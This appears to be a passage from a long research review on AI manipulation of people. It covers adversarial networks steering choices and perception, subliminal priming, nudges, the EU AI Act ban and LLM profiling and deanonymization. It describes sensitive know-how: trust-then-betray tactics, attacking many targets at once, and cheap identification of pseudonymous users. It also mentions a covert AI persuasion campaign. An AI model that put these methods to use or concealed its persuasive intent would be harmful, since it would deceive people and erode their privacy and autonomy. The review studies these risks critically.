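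Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, studied how a neural network could manipulate people's choices in three games. They trained one network to predict how people play and a second, the adversary, to manipulate the first. In the simplest game, a player chose between two squares 100 times, and some choices earned a cent. The adversary had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square but could decide when. The 157 new players who faced it chose its target square 70 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected if they had no preference. The adversary put rewards on the target when the player was likely to choose it, and used up the other square's rewards when the player was unlikely to find them.

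The second game asked people to press a key when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary rearranged when the rare shapes appeared, which raised the average number of mistakes in 350 trials from 9.5 to 11.7. In the third game, an investor received 20 units in each of ten rounds and could give any part of them to a partner. The experimenters tripled that amount, and the partner decided how much to return. An adversary trained to maximize its own earnings as the partner repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. It earned more than a partner who repaid at random. Con artists build trust in the same way, so this game comes closest to manipulation outside the laboratory. Another adversary, trained to make the outcome fair, narrowed the gap between the two players' earnings.

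These players had no prior reason to care which square they pressed, so the adversary never had to overcome a real preference. It was also less effective on people, who chose the target square 70 percent of the time, than on the network that imitated them, which chose it 76 percent of the time. Another adversary, which Dezfouli and colleagues had trained against a standard learning algorithm, got the imitation network to choose the target only 58 percent of the time, so an attack that works on a poor model of a person can lose most of its effect on a better one.

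A competition based on the same game tested whether mathematical models steer people better than psychological insight does. Its organizers, Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025), concluded in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* that the models were more effective. Yet one of the most successful entries came from a hunch. *Behind RaCaS*, written by members of the team responsible, says that colleagues who tried early versions of the game kept saying they had figured out its logic. The team therefore placed the target square's rewards in a pattern that players could follow, and disrupted the pattern when they strayed. Players chose that square 69.8 percent of the time. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem add in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* that this preference put players at a relative disadvantage.

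The hunch and the trained adversary produced almost the same figure in different ways. Perhaps 70 percent is close to the most anyone can achieve in this game, though the rule that both squares must carry equal rewards would limit any manipulator.

### Steering perception and brain activity

Images have provided the closest human parallel to attacks on neural networks. A change to a picture that most people would dismiss as noise can make an image classifier mistake an elephant for a clock. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such changes also affect people. In three of its experiments, each with nearly 400 participants, people looked at two almost identical versions of one picture for as long as they liked and picked the one that looked more like, say, a cat, even if the picture showed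 something else entirely. They favored the version altered to look like a cat to a neural network. The effect was reliable but small, with an average bias between 0.03 and 0.07, where zero means no influence. Participants could show this bias without mistaking the picture for a cat, by leaning toward one version when the obvious content gave no guidance.

Even this much agreement between people and machines depends on how researchers ask the question. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* re-examined an earlier study in which people often guessed the label a network gave to a strange image. When the wrong choices also resembled the image, people's agreement with the network fell to near chance.

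Stronger effects are possible with a better model of human vision. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used networks trained to withstand adversarial changes, which makes them respond to images more like people do. Small image changes designed on these networks strongly and precisely altered what people saw, while changes of the same size designed on ordinary networks did not. Gaziv and colleagues call these shortcuts from one perceived category to another "wormholes". It is unknown whether every image has a wormhole nearby, or which wormholes work on everyone. This is the most worrying of the image results because it suggests that people had seemed robust partly because attackers were using the wrong models. However, changing which animal someone sees in a photograph falls far short of changing what they want.

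Researchers have also steered activity in parts of the brain that deal with meaning. For *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models* (2024), Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues recorded brain activity in five people reading 1,000 six-word sentences. They used GPT-2 XL, an early language model, to predict how strongly the brain's language network would respond to any sentence. They then searched about 1.8 million sentences for those with the highest and lowest predicted responses, and showed 250 of each to three new people. Compared with ordinary sentences, the high-prediction sentences raised the response by 85.7 percent and the low-prediction ones lowered it by 97.5 percent. With four more people and a different way of presenting the sentences, the figures were 12.9 and 56.6 percent, so the direction of the effect is much better established than its size.

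This control is limited. Surprising and badly formed sentences, such as "Turin loves me not, nor will", produced stronger responses in the network, while sentences such as "We were sitting on the couch" suppressed it. The researchers were therefore mostly controlling how hard the network worked rather than what people believed. Evelina Fedorenko, one of the team, explains in *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) that this network is distinct from the brain's systems for knowledge and reasoning.

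More recent studies deal more directly with emotion. *NeuroVolve* (2025) describes images generated to target the amygdala, a region involved in fear and other feelings. The images changed amygdala activity as predicted in new participants. *MindPilot* (2026) presents a system that repeatedly adjusts an image in response to electrical signals from the viewer's scalp, but in its emotion-regulation task the system used the viewer's own ratings instead of brain signals. An ordinary picture of a snake can also activate the amygdala without changing the viewer's values. None of these experiments tested whether an optimized input can change what a person cares about, either temporarily or permanently.

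### Searching for a human adversarial example

The argument for extreme control is that a human brain, like an artificial network, must respond badly to some inputs, and that a capable attacker could find them. Veerabadran and colleagues cite a theoretical claim that any classifier, human or machine, has adversarial examples if its inputs are complex enough and it sometimes errs on ordinary noisy ones, as humans do. Wei Dai now suspects, more broadly, that people behave sensibly only within a small region of possible situations. He once thought that human values probably had something like software bugs, which cause trouble in rare cases.

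Even if harmful inputs exist, an attacker has to find them. With a copy of an artificial network, an attacker can calculate how to change each pixel, test millions of variants and reset the network after each failure. None of this is possible with a person, who tolerates few trials and remembers the failures, so the attacker must look for inputs that work on a model of the person and hope they also work on the person. In the square-choosing game, the results carried over only partly.

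Current models of individual people are poor. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people to report their beliefs after every message from an AI persuader. Of the 84 people whose beliefs they traced, about half barely changed their minds, while the rest shifted by about 44 points out of 100 on average, mostly early in the conversation. When the researchers told a language model to play the listener, it was too easily swayed by a persuader that only repeated its position. In one case, a conversation with GPT-5 hardly affected the simulated listener's belief, while bare repetition shifted it by 89 points. Repetition ranked first or second among six persuaders with these simulated listeners, but last with a simulator that explicitly tracked connected beliefs. An attacker who practiced on the first kind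 of simulator would overrate repetition.

The better simulator still predicted individuals' beliefs only slightly more accurately than a crude guess. In a small test on one topic, its forecasts of what specific people would believe afterwards were off by an average of 0.143 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.151 for guessing from another participant with similar starting beliefs. This only weakly supports the idea that a persuader can know in advance what will work on a given person. But the result describes 2026 models, and more data about each person might improve them considerably. A running copy of the target's own brain would remove most of the difficulty.

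### Narrow channels, unpredictable brains and the option to leave

Words carry little information compared with everything that differs between two brains. A persuader who sees only what someone says and does may miss the differences that determine whether an attempt at persuasion works. Similarly, two computers can display identical screens while one runs Windows and the other Linux, and an attack written for one will usually fail on the other. Intelligence may not make up for the missing information, just as a superb chess player who starts with half the pieces will probably lose to a mediocre one.

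This is a good argument against arbitrary control, which would require setting a brain to an exact state, but it is weaker against lesser forms of influence. A narrow channel limits how much a persuader can build in someone's mind from scratch, but not how strongly the person reacts. A ten-word phone call about an injured child can make a parent abandon everything else, because the words trigger motives the parent already has. Voice, video and years of daily conversation also carry far more information than one block of text.

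A second argument for an upper limit compares the brain to the weather, which nobody can forecast far ahead because tiny differences grow. Scientists have triggered seizures in rats by activating particular neurons, but they needed direct access to the brain, and producing a coherent action would be much harder than causing a seizure, which is a general breakdown of function. However, a persuader doesn't need to forecast a whole conversation, let alone the activity of every neuron. In the square-choosing game, the adversary watched each choice and adjusted the next reward. Unpredictability is a much bigger obstacle to preparing a perfect speech in advance than to steering someone who keeps responding.

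Differences between people matter less than they might seem to, because some susceptibilities are common. The sentences, the amygdala images and the reward schedules all worked on people whose data the researchers had not used to build their models. But an attack that relies only on common susceptibilities may affect each person just a little. To control a particular person, the attacker also needs to know how that person differs from others.

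The option to walk away is probably the best protection people have. Nearly all the experiments paid people to stay and concentrate, whereas someone being berated by an AI can ordinarily close the laptop. Hypnotists seem to depend on people who are willing to go along with them, and salespeople succeed largely by finding customers who already want to buy. But leaving is harder when the persuader is also a colleague, a companion or the system someone uses to do their job. People also have to want to leave. Some chatbot users have developed delusions or intense attachments and damaged their own lives as a result. These people may have been unusually vulnerable, so their cases are weak evidence about the average user. But they do show that long contact can have effects that no single conversation would, even when nobody planned them.

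Experiments have barely tested long exposure to persuasion. The eight-week covert campaign on basic income had little effect, but its assistant seldom raised the subject and never tried to befriend anyone. Cult leaders spend months on recruits and isolate them from other people, and no ethics committee would allow a researcher to do the same.

Many attempts favor the attacker more clearly. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of success, 100 attempts would give a 63 percent chance that at least one worked. Attempts on the same person are not independent, since a failure may put them on guard, and someone who has resisted ten attempts is probably harder to persuade than average. An attacker can avoid this by trying 100 different people once each. This does not help an attacker who needs to convert a particular judge, but a company may be in serious danger if any one employee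 could hand over a password, even when each employee is unlikely to be persuaded.

### Whether explicit reasoning protects people

Another AI safety researcher thought Wei Dai's comparison with machine learning was weaker than it looks, and replied that explicit reasoning can catch the mistakes of gut feeling. An image classifier fails on pictures almost identical to those it learned from, whereas human reasoning has held up far from the conditions in which it evolved. On this view, considered judgments about values need not go badly wrong in strange situations, even though snap judgments may well do so.

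Wei Dai answered that people may reason their way to the right conclusion, given time and friendly people to talk to, but still be wrong for years first. Perhaps only a small minority would ever reach it. He cited Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults as cases in which humans had already exploited this weakness. He added that even when reasoning and gut feeling disagree, a person can be so confident in one that it overrides the other.

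The experiments give some support to both sides. Current AI seems to persuade mainly by giving people facts and arguments, so it relies on their explicit reasoning instead of bypassing it. The players who fell for a pattern of rewards were also trying to reason, and their belief that they understood the game helped to mislead them. But reasoning protected people in the conspiracy theory experiments, where those who had accepted bad arguments changed their minds after a rebuttal supplied what the first persuader had left out.

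A person who notices that an argument conflicts with a strong intuition still has to decide which to trust. Wei Dai points out that nobody knows which choice is safe when the conflict is about values. If the decision can wait, the person can delay it and consult someone the persuader did not choose, so a persuader who knows this has good reason to invent a deadline.

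## Subliminal and nonconscious influence

Waiting and asking a friend help only people who know that someone is trying to influence them. Influence can escape notice in three ways, which popular accounts often confuse. A subliminal stimulus is too brief or too faint to perceive, like a word that flashes for a hundredth of a second before a pattern covers it. People can also see a stimulus but not notice its effect on them, as when shoppers buy more of whatever is at eye level. Or the sender may deliver the message openly and hide only the intention behind it, as in the covert chatbot campaign on basic income.

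Concealing an intention doesn't require any special psychological mechanism, because the sender can still use ordinary arguments. A bolder claim is that something a person never saw, or never thought about, can change what they do.

### Messages below the threshold of awareness

The fear of subliminal advertising goes back to a hoax. On September 12, 1957, the market researcher James Vicary told a press conference that he had flashed "Eat popcorn" and "Drink Coca-Cola" onto a cinema screen in Fort Lee, New Jersey, every five seconds during the film *Picnic*. Scientific American's *How Advertisements Manipulate Behavior* puts each flash at three milliseconds, and Discover's *Whatever Happened to . . . Subliminal Advertising?* puts it at a third of a millisecond. Vicary claimed popcorn sales had risen by 57.7 percent and Coca-Cola sales by 18.1 percent. In 1962 he admitted that he had collected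 too little data to be meaningful, and nobody has reproduced his result.

Subliminal self-help tapes later became a commercial product, and the psychologist Anthony Greenwald and his colleagues tested some in *Double-Blind Tests of Subliminal Self-Help Audiotapes* (1991). They recruited 237 people who wanted a better memory or higher self-esteem and gave each a tape to use for a month. They swapped some of the labels, so some people who thought they had a memory tape were listening to a self-esteem tape. Neither kind of tape had its advertised effect. Users of both kinds improved somewhat in both memory and self-esteem, and more than a third of participants believed they had improved in the way the label promised.

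Karremans, Stroebe and Claus (2006), in *Beyond Vicary's fantasies*, revived the idea in a more modest form. While people did a visual task, the researchers flashed the words "Lipton Ice" 25 times for 23 milliseconds each, or, for a control group, the meaningless string "Npeic Tol". The first group was more likely to choose Lipton Ice over a mineral water afterwards, but only if they were thirsty. A second experiment, in which the researchers made half of the participants thirsty with a salty candy, had the same result. *Subliminal priming and persuasion* (Strahan, Spencer and Zanna, 2002) had reported earlier experiments in which the effect similarly depended on people's motives.

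Attempts to repeat the drinks result have had mixed success. Bermeitinger, Goelz and colleagues (2009), in *The hidden persuaders break into the tired brain*, pointed out that 23 milliseconds is rather long, since some people can identify words shown for only 17. They flashed invented logos for 10 milliseconds while 64 people played a computer game, and let them take glucose tablets from two bowls, each marked with one of the logos. Only the tired players ate more from the bowl whose logo they had unknowingly seen.

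In *Drink coca-cola, eat popcorn, and choose powerade* (Smarandescu and Shimp, 2015), a subliminally flashed brand name affected what thirsty people chose in a simulated shop, but the effect disappeared when 15 minutes passed between the flash and the choice. *Effects of subliminal brand priming on subsequent consumer choice?* (Huestegge, 2024) found hints of an effect among 230 people, then none among 146 who were all thirsty. Even if the effect is real, it would give advertisers little advantage over an ordinary poster, because they would have to reach people who are already thirsty and minutes from a purchase.

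A warning may also weaken subliminal influence. The British Psychological Society describes a 2013 experiment in which telling people about the hidden messages seemed to protect them. Warnings may not work as well in ordinary life, because the one in the experiment was so obviously connected to the choice people then made.

### Visible words and walking speed

The best-known claim about visible stimuli concerns priming, in which exposure to one idea affects how a person responds to something else. In 1996 the psychologist John Bargh and two colleagues had students unscramble sentences, some containing words associated with old age, and then timed them as they walked down a corridor. Those who had read the old-age words walked more slowly. Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026), a critical analysis of the research, reports that there were two experiments with 30 people each and that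 the groups differed by 1.04 and 0.79 standard deviations, which are very large effects for such a small intervention.

Doyen, Klein and colleagues (2012), in *Behavioral Priming*, repeated Bargh's experiment with 120 Belgian students, using infrared sensors instead of a stopwatch. Students primed by reading words about old age took 6.27 seconds to walk the distance and the others took 6.39, so the words had not slowed them. The researchers then repeated the test with 50 students and ten experimenters. They told half of the experimenters to expect primed students to walk more slowly, and the other half to expect them to walk faster. In the group told to expect slower walking, the sensors showed the effect Bargh had reported (6.95 seconds for primed students against 6.52 for the others). In the other group, the sensors showed no difference, although the experimenters' own stopwatches recorded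 the primed students as faster.

The experimenters' manner seems to have affected how the students walked, even though every experimenter followed a strict script. If so, this was also nonconscious influence, but it came from someone in the room who could react to the student. The result is only suggestive, because there were only about 25 students for each kind of experimenter. Bargh replied that his own experimenter had not known which students had read the words, which would rule out this explanation of his results.

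A simpler explanation is luck. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5 percent of the time. Replication Index combined the studies available by 2012, corrected for failed studies that were missing, and got an average effect of 0.42. If that were the true effect, an experiment with 30 people would reach significance only about one time in five, and two in a row would do so about 4 percent of the time. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who believed in priming, asked its leading researchers to settle the matter with large, rigorous replications, but they never did.

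Psychologists still disagree about priming in general. *Priming Behavior* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2023) pooled 351 studies of how incidental words and images affect what people do, and found an average effect of 0.37 that stayed positive after several corrections for bias. But only three of its 224 reports were preregistered, and Replication Index's *Priming* (2026) notes that the average effect in those three was 0.02. It also notes that about 84 percent of the effects involved visible stimuli, so the overall average is weak evidence about subliminal ones.

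*Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies* (Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues, 2024) provides the most telling evidence, from 70 close replications. Of the 18 that involved an original researcher, 12 succeeded, and the average effect was 0.40. None of the 52 by independent teams succeeded, and their average effect was 0.002. Priming may be sensitive to details of the setting that the original researchers know best, as its defenders argue, but an effect that other trained psychologists can't reproduce on purpose would be of little use to an attacker.

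The effects that have held up are much narrower. People who have just read "doctor" recognize "nurse" faster, and *Priming of Social Distance?* reports that hundreds of laboratories have directly replicated effects of this sort. *Mechanisms of Masked Priming* (Van den Bussche, Van den Noortgate and Reynvoet, 2009), a review of experiments in which people can't consciously see the first word, found evidence of a similar effect. But Greenwald, who developed a reliable way to produce such an effect, found that the hidden word had to come within a tenth of a second of the word people were judging. He called unconscious thought "a pretty dumb but fast processor" (University of Washington, *UW psychologists develop first reproducible method showing subliminal messages can influence behavior*, 1996). Effects on choices are less certain, and where they appear they are brief and depend on something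 the person already wants.

### Nudges and publication bias

There is far more evidence on nudges, a form of influence that people can see but may not think about. A nudge steers people by changing how a choice is set up without removing any options, for example by enrolling employees in a pension plan unless they opt out. In 2022, Stephanie Mertens and colleagues combined more than 440 effects from over 200 studies and reported an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues reanalyzed the data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (2022) and got 0.04.

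Publication bias, the tendency for journals to print successes and for failures to stay in a drawer, can open such a gap without any fraud. Suppose that a nudge truly shifts behavior by 0.1 standard deviations, and that 1,000 teams each test it on 100 people, half of them in a control group. Chance makes the teams' estimates scatter around 0.1, typically by about 0.2 in either direction. An estimate has to be about 0.4 or more to count as a significant success, and about 70 teams will be lucky enough to get one. Their estimates average about 0.49. If journals publish all 70 and a tenth of the other 930, whose estimates average about 0.07, the published average will be

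(70 × 0.49 + 93 × 0.07) / 163 ≈ 0.25,

or two and a half times the truth. If each team had tested 2,000 people, the same publishing habits would give an average of about 0.12, because large experiments need less luck to reach significance. Statisticians use this difference to detect the bias. When small studies report bigger effects than large ones, they can estimate how many failures are missing, or work out what an extremely large study would have found. Maier and colleagues combined several methods of both kinds and gave more weight to those that fitted the data better.

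The paper's title reports a lack of evidence for an average effect, which is easy to misread as evidence that there is none. Across all nudges, the corrected data were about equally consistent with an average effect and with none. They strongly suggested that giving people information alone has no average effect. For nudges that change the structure of a choice, such as defaults, the estimated average effect was 0.12, with plausible values from 0 to 0.43.

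The average may not be very meaningful anyway. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, got corrected averages between −0.01 and 0.08 from the same data, but stressed how much the effects seemed to vary. Even assuming severe publication bias, 95 percent of the effects would lie within one standard deviation of the average. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, argues that averaging such different interventions produces a meaningless number, with or without correction. That criticism of the 0.43 seems right, but it also means that an average near zero can't rule out a few powerful nudges.

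*The Power and Peril of Precise vs. Round Health Message Interventions* cites a comparison in which nudges in academic papers changed behavior by an average of 8.7 percentage points, while those that specialist "nudge units" ran for governments and other organizations changed it by 1.4. The nudge units' results don't depend on which studies journals choose to publish. A change of 1.4 points can still be valuable to a government or a manipulator that writes to millions of people.

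Nudges also seem to work without concealment. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a review of research on emotion and self-control, reports that people's susceptibility to a nudge depends on whether they already wanted the option it favors, and that telling them about the nudge makes no difference. Disclosure may therefore be a weak defense, though a nudge toward something a person already wants is less of a threat.

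### The Facebook emotion experiment

For a week in January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 people without telling them. It withheld some posts containing positive words from one group and some containing negative words from another. Users could see the posts they received but not which ones were missing, so they had no way of noticing the influence. Facebook researcher Adam Kramer and two academic colleagues published the results of the experiment in 2014.

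Users who saw fewer positive posts wrote about one fewer positive word per thousand, and very slightly more negative ones. Users who saw fewer negative posts changed in the opposite direction. The largest of these effects was about 0.02 standard deviations, which only a very large experiment could have detected. The researchers counted words and did not measure feelings, so users may simply have matched the tone of what they were reading. The experiment caused an outcry mainly because nobody had specifically agreed to take part, an objection that doesn't depend on the size of the effect.

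### What machine search might find

Psychologists have tested relatively few stimuli, mostly ones they devised themselves and often on small groups of students. An AI system could generate millions, test them on the users of a large platform and adapt them to the person and the moment. Researchers have used neural networks to optimize images and sentences, and these searches found inputs that few people would have guessed. The failure of Bargh's word list therefore doesn't prove that no list would work.

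Searching through many possible messages seems least likely to help with subliminal ones, mainly because a ten-millisecond flash conveys very little and its effects soon fade, and better content would fix neither problem. AI models can pass traits to one another through data that look meaningless to people, but nobody has shown anything comparable in humans. Search has more scope with visible stimuli, because the effects of nudges appear to vary so much. If a few nudges work very well on certain people at certain times, a system that tries every combination could find them. However, Szaszi and colleagues suspect that much of the variation comes from publication bias. And if nudges work mainly on people who already want the option, search may be better at finding those people than at changing anyone else's mind.

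A search would also produce many false discoveries, for the same reason journals do. If a system tried 10,000 useless messages on 100 people each, the best of them would appear to have an effect of nearly 0.8 standard deviations by luck. Convincing evidence would therefore require a test on new people, with the message and outcome fixed in advance and a similar but unoptimized message for comparison. For a subliminal effect, researchers would also have to test whether participants could detect the stimulus. *How not to demonstrate unconscious priming* (2024) says that many past experiments, including some by its own authors, did not meet the necessary standards. An independent team would then need to replicate the result, preferably on a choice that matters and after a delay.

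An experiment would need about 12,500 participants to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect as small as 0.05 standard deviations. Few university laboratories can recruit that many, but a large platform easily can. If such small effects exist, a company may well find them first, and it would have little reason to publish them.

### The European Union's ban

The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI systems since February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) covers systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behavior by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably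 likely to cause significant harm. Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that distort people's behavior by exploiting their age, disability or social or economic situation, if significant harm is likely. The maximum fine for a company is €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The EU AI Act names subliminal techniques first, although they have the weakest evidence behind them. Even if an AI system had run Vicary's campaign and it had worked, the Act's prohibition probably would not have covered it, since buying popcorn is not a significant harm. A separate EU directive does ban subliminal techniques in audiovisual advertising, whether or not they cause harm. The AI Act's prohibition has little downside, because hardly anyone has a good reason to use such techniques, and it would become useful if a search ever found one that worked.

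The words "manipulative or deceptive" matter more in practice. A recital (an explanatory note at the start of the Act) extends them to techniques that people are aware of but cannot control or resist. This fits the evidence on nudges better than a rule against hidden influence would. A chatbot that lied to someone to get their savings would clearly violate the Act. A system that picks one true argument from a thousand is a harder case, since a regulator would have to show that withholding the rest had appreciably impaired the reader's judgment. The word "purposefully" is also hard to apply to a system that learned a technique because it increased sales, without anyone choosing it. The recital helps a little because it does not require anyone to have intended the harm.

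Proving that someone would otherwise have decided differently may be the biggest difficulty. An experiment could show that a feed led one percent more users to gamble, but not which of them would have gambled anyway. The article mentions groups as well as individuals, so a difference between two large groups might be enough, if a regulator could get the company's data. But small effects on many people may not count as significant harm to any of them. The Facebook experiment, which changed about one word in a thousand, would almost certainly have been lawful under this article.

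## Limiting the data that manipulators can use

The EU's ban applies to manipulative systems that already exist. Defenders can also act earlier, by denying manipulators the data they need to tailor an attack to one person. How much this helps depends on what AI can learn about people and how much a manipulator gains from knowing it.

### How a personal model works

To build a personal model, a company collects records of someone's behavior, infers traits from them and predicts how the person will respond to different messages. It then tests some of the messages and uses the results to update the model. A betting app might record that a customer bets most heavily on Friday nights after his team has lost. The company infers that he chases losses and predicts that a free bet will tempt him more at eleven that night than on Monday morning. It sends the offer at both times, to him and to similar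 customers, and keeps the time that works better.

Language models can now do much of this work. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) describes systems that draw inferences from what users do to help predict their next actions and goals. A mistaken inference about the customer's character will spoil the predictions that rely on it.

### What AI can infer about a person

Companies could infer personality from online behavior well before modern chatbots. In *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (2015), Wu Youyou, Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell compared human and computer judgments of 86,220 volunteers. The volunteers completed a 100-item personality questionnaire, and a computer predicted their scores from the pages and other items they had "liked" on Facebook. Its predictions correlated at 0.56 with the volunteers' own scores, compared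 with 0.49 for judgments by their Facebook friends. According to Stanford University's *New Stanford research finds computers are better judges of personality* (2015), the computer needed 10 likes to be more accurate than a work colleague, 70 for a friend, 150 for a family member and 300 for a spouse. The average user had about 227 likes.

These results are easy to overstate. A correlation of 0.56 leaves about two thirds of the variation in people's scores unexplained. The human judges filled in only a 10-item questionnaire, which probably made their judgments less precise. Guessing someone's answers to a personality test better than their spouse can also falls far short of knowing what would change that person's mind.

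Ordinary writing reveals more concrete facts. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, gave GPT-4 the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked it to infer eight attributes, including age, income and location. Its first guess was right 85.5 percent of the time. In one example, a writer complains about waiting for a "hook turn", and the model guesses Melbourne, where drivers use that maneuver. The researchers estimated that using the model cost a hundredth as much as hiring human labelers. But they had worked out the correct answers by reading the profiles themselves, so the accuracy figure measures agreement with careful human readers. They had also picked forums where people were likely to mention personal details. Most online activity is noisier, as the survey *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) points out, and an attacker doesn't know beforehand which attributes it reveals.

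More recent models can often work out who wrote a text. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 one text at a time, without web access or a list of candidates. It identified who wrote 55 percent of 15,000 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference, although neither the reviews nor their authorship had been public. It also gave the username for 69 percent of comments by Reddit users who had posted more than 500 times in the past year. This works only on people whose writing was probably in the model's training data. Another model, Opus 5.5, could not identify who wrote any of 91 stories by authors unfamiliar to it.

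People who have published little are less exposed to this method, but an attacker can also search the web. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn pages, and removed everything that directly identified them. An AI agent with web search correctly identified 226 of them, or 67 percent, and nine in ten of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. Lermen and colleagues accept that people who link to their LinkedIn pages are easier to find than most. Even so, the low price matters because pseudonyms have protected people mainly by making them too much trouble to identify.

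Conversations with chatbots are another source of personal data. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), Wang, Keedy and colleagues had one AI play people seeking support, using 240 profiles from an American health survey, and another infer the profiles from the conversations. A single conversation exposed 33 to 41 percent of a 21-attribute profile, and 76.5 percent of the first guesses were correct. The AI playing the user was told to treat personal information as private, but it may have been worse at this than a guarded human. Some facts are harder to infer than others. In *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems* (2026), 80 percent of GPT-5.2's inferences about users' interests scored highly, compared with 67 percent for where they lived and 45 percent for the makeup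 of their families.

An AI can profile people even if they write nothing. *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025) reports that researchers reconstructed profiles of Australian users from only the ads they had seen. An AI correctly guessed which party they supported 41.6 percent of the time, much better than guessing from how common each party's supporters were.

Personality remains harder to infer than facts. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) cites earlier studies in which language models' judgments correlated at only about 0.25 to 0.40 with people's own ratings. *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (Wright, Ringwald and colleagues, 2026) reports better results from recordings of people's streams of thought and daily video diaries. Averaging the scores of several models gave the best agreement with self-ratings, comparable to or above the agreement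 typically achieved by people who know the person. But the University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind* notes that the study did not test the models directly against the participants' friends or family.

Predicting how someone will respond to a message is even harder, as Moore and colleagues found with their simulated listeners. AI is currently good at identifying people, fair at judging what they are like and poor at predicting what would persuade them.

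### When knowing the target helps

Even a perfect model is useful only if different messages work on different people. Suppose that half of a population responds to message A 12 percent of the time and to message B 8 percent of the time, and the other half does the reverse. Sending everyone the same message gets a response from 10 percent, and sending each person the better one gets 12 percent. If the model assigns people to the right half only 70 percent of the time, the result is

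0.7 × 12 + 0.3 × 8 = 10.8 percent,

so most of the gain disappears. If message A works better on everyone, tailoring gains nothing however accurate the model is.

The best-known evidence that tailoring works is *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017), which reports on three Facebook campaigns that reached more than 3.7 million people. For a beauty retailer, the researchers wrote some advertisements for extraverts and others for introverts, and showed both kinds to women whose likes suggested one trait or the other. Women who saw an advertisement that matched their presumed personality were 1.54 times as likely to buy something (about 15 purchases per 100,000 women instead of 10), but matching had no effect on clicks. In a second campaign, for a crossword app, matching raised installations by 31 percent, mainly among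 people who scored low on openness to new experiences.

An increase of five purchases per 100,000 people can be worth a lot to an advertiser, but it is weak evidence of how vulnerable any one person is. Showing the extravert advertisements to extraverts instead of introverts cut the cost of each sale from £15.93 to £8.32. Matz and colleagues consider their estimates conservative because they targeted each person using a single like.

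Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected in 2018 that the campaigns were not properly randomized. Facebook's software shows each advertisement to the people it predicts will respond, so the matched and mismatched versions may have reached different kinds of women within the same personality group. Later evidence supports their general point. Burtch and Moakler (2025), in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, examined 181,890 tests that compared versions of an advertisement on Facebook and Meta's other platforms, and found clear differences between the audiences. They found no meaningful difference in 3,204 tests that compared people who could see an advertisement with a control group who could not. The extra purchases in Matz's campaign were real, but some may have resulted from Facebook's own predictions about who would buy.

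Experiments that assign messages at random avoid this problem. Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 820 people debate either another person or GPT-4, and gave some of these opponents basic demographic information about the person they were debating. In the working paper, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), people who debated GPT-4 when it had this information had 81.7 percent higher odds of moving toward their opponent's view than people who debated a human. That would raise a 50 percent chance to about 65 percent. This figure combines the effect of personal data with the effect of replacing a human with an AI, though readers often attribute it all to personalization. GPT-4 without the data also did better than humans, but by a smaller amount that could be due to chance. The first result was statistically significant and the second wasn't, but that doesn't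 show that the data caused the difference between them.

*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found that political messages GPT-4 tailored to each participant's data were no more persuasive, on average, than its generic messages. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found no clear advantage from customization. In the much larger British study of 19 models, personalization consistently added less than one percentage point to the models' persuasive effect, according to AISI's *How do AI models persuade?*. Telling the models to emphasize facts and evidence made them 27 percent more persuasive than simply telling them to persuade.

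Some experiments do suggest that tailoring makes messages more persuasive. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, people in Britain found political advertisements more persuasive when the content suited their personality. But participants only rated how persuasive each advertisement was, and the study did not measure whether their views changed. Such ratings are an imperfect substitute, since the paper cites a correlation of 0.41 between them and attitudes or intentions. If tailoring does give an advantage, telling people about it may not help much. In a pilot study described in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, a pop-up warning had no significant effect.

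On balance, knowing a few facts about someone seems to add little to a good general argument. This fits the finding that AI persuades mainly by supplying information, since a strong set of facts probably persuades many kinds of people.

### Demographics and long observation

Demographics are only a small part of the information an attacker could use. Millions of people share roughly the same age, sex and politics, but an AI that has talked with one person every day for a year could have learned which arguments she found embarrassing, whom she trusts, how she makes decisions when she is tired, and which of its earlier attempts to persuade her worked.

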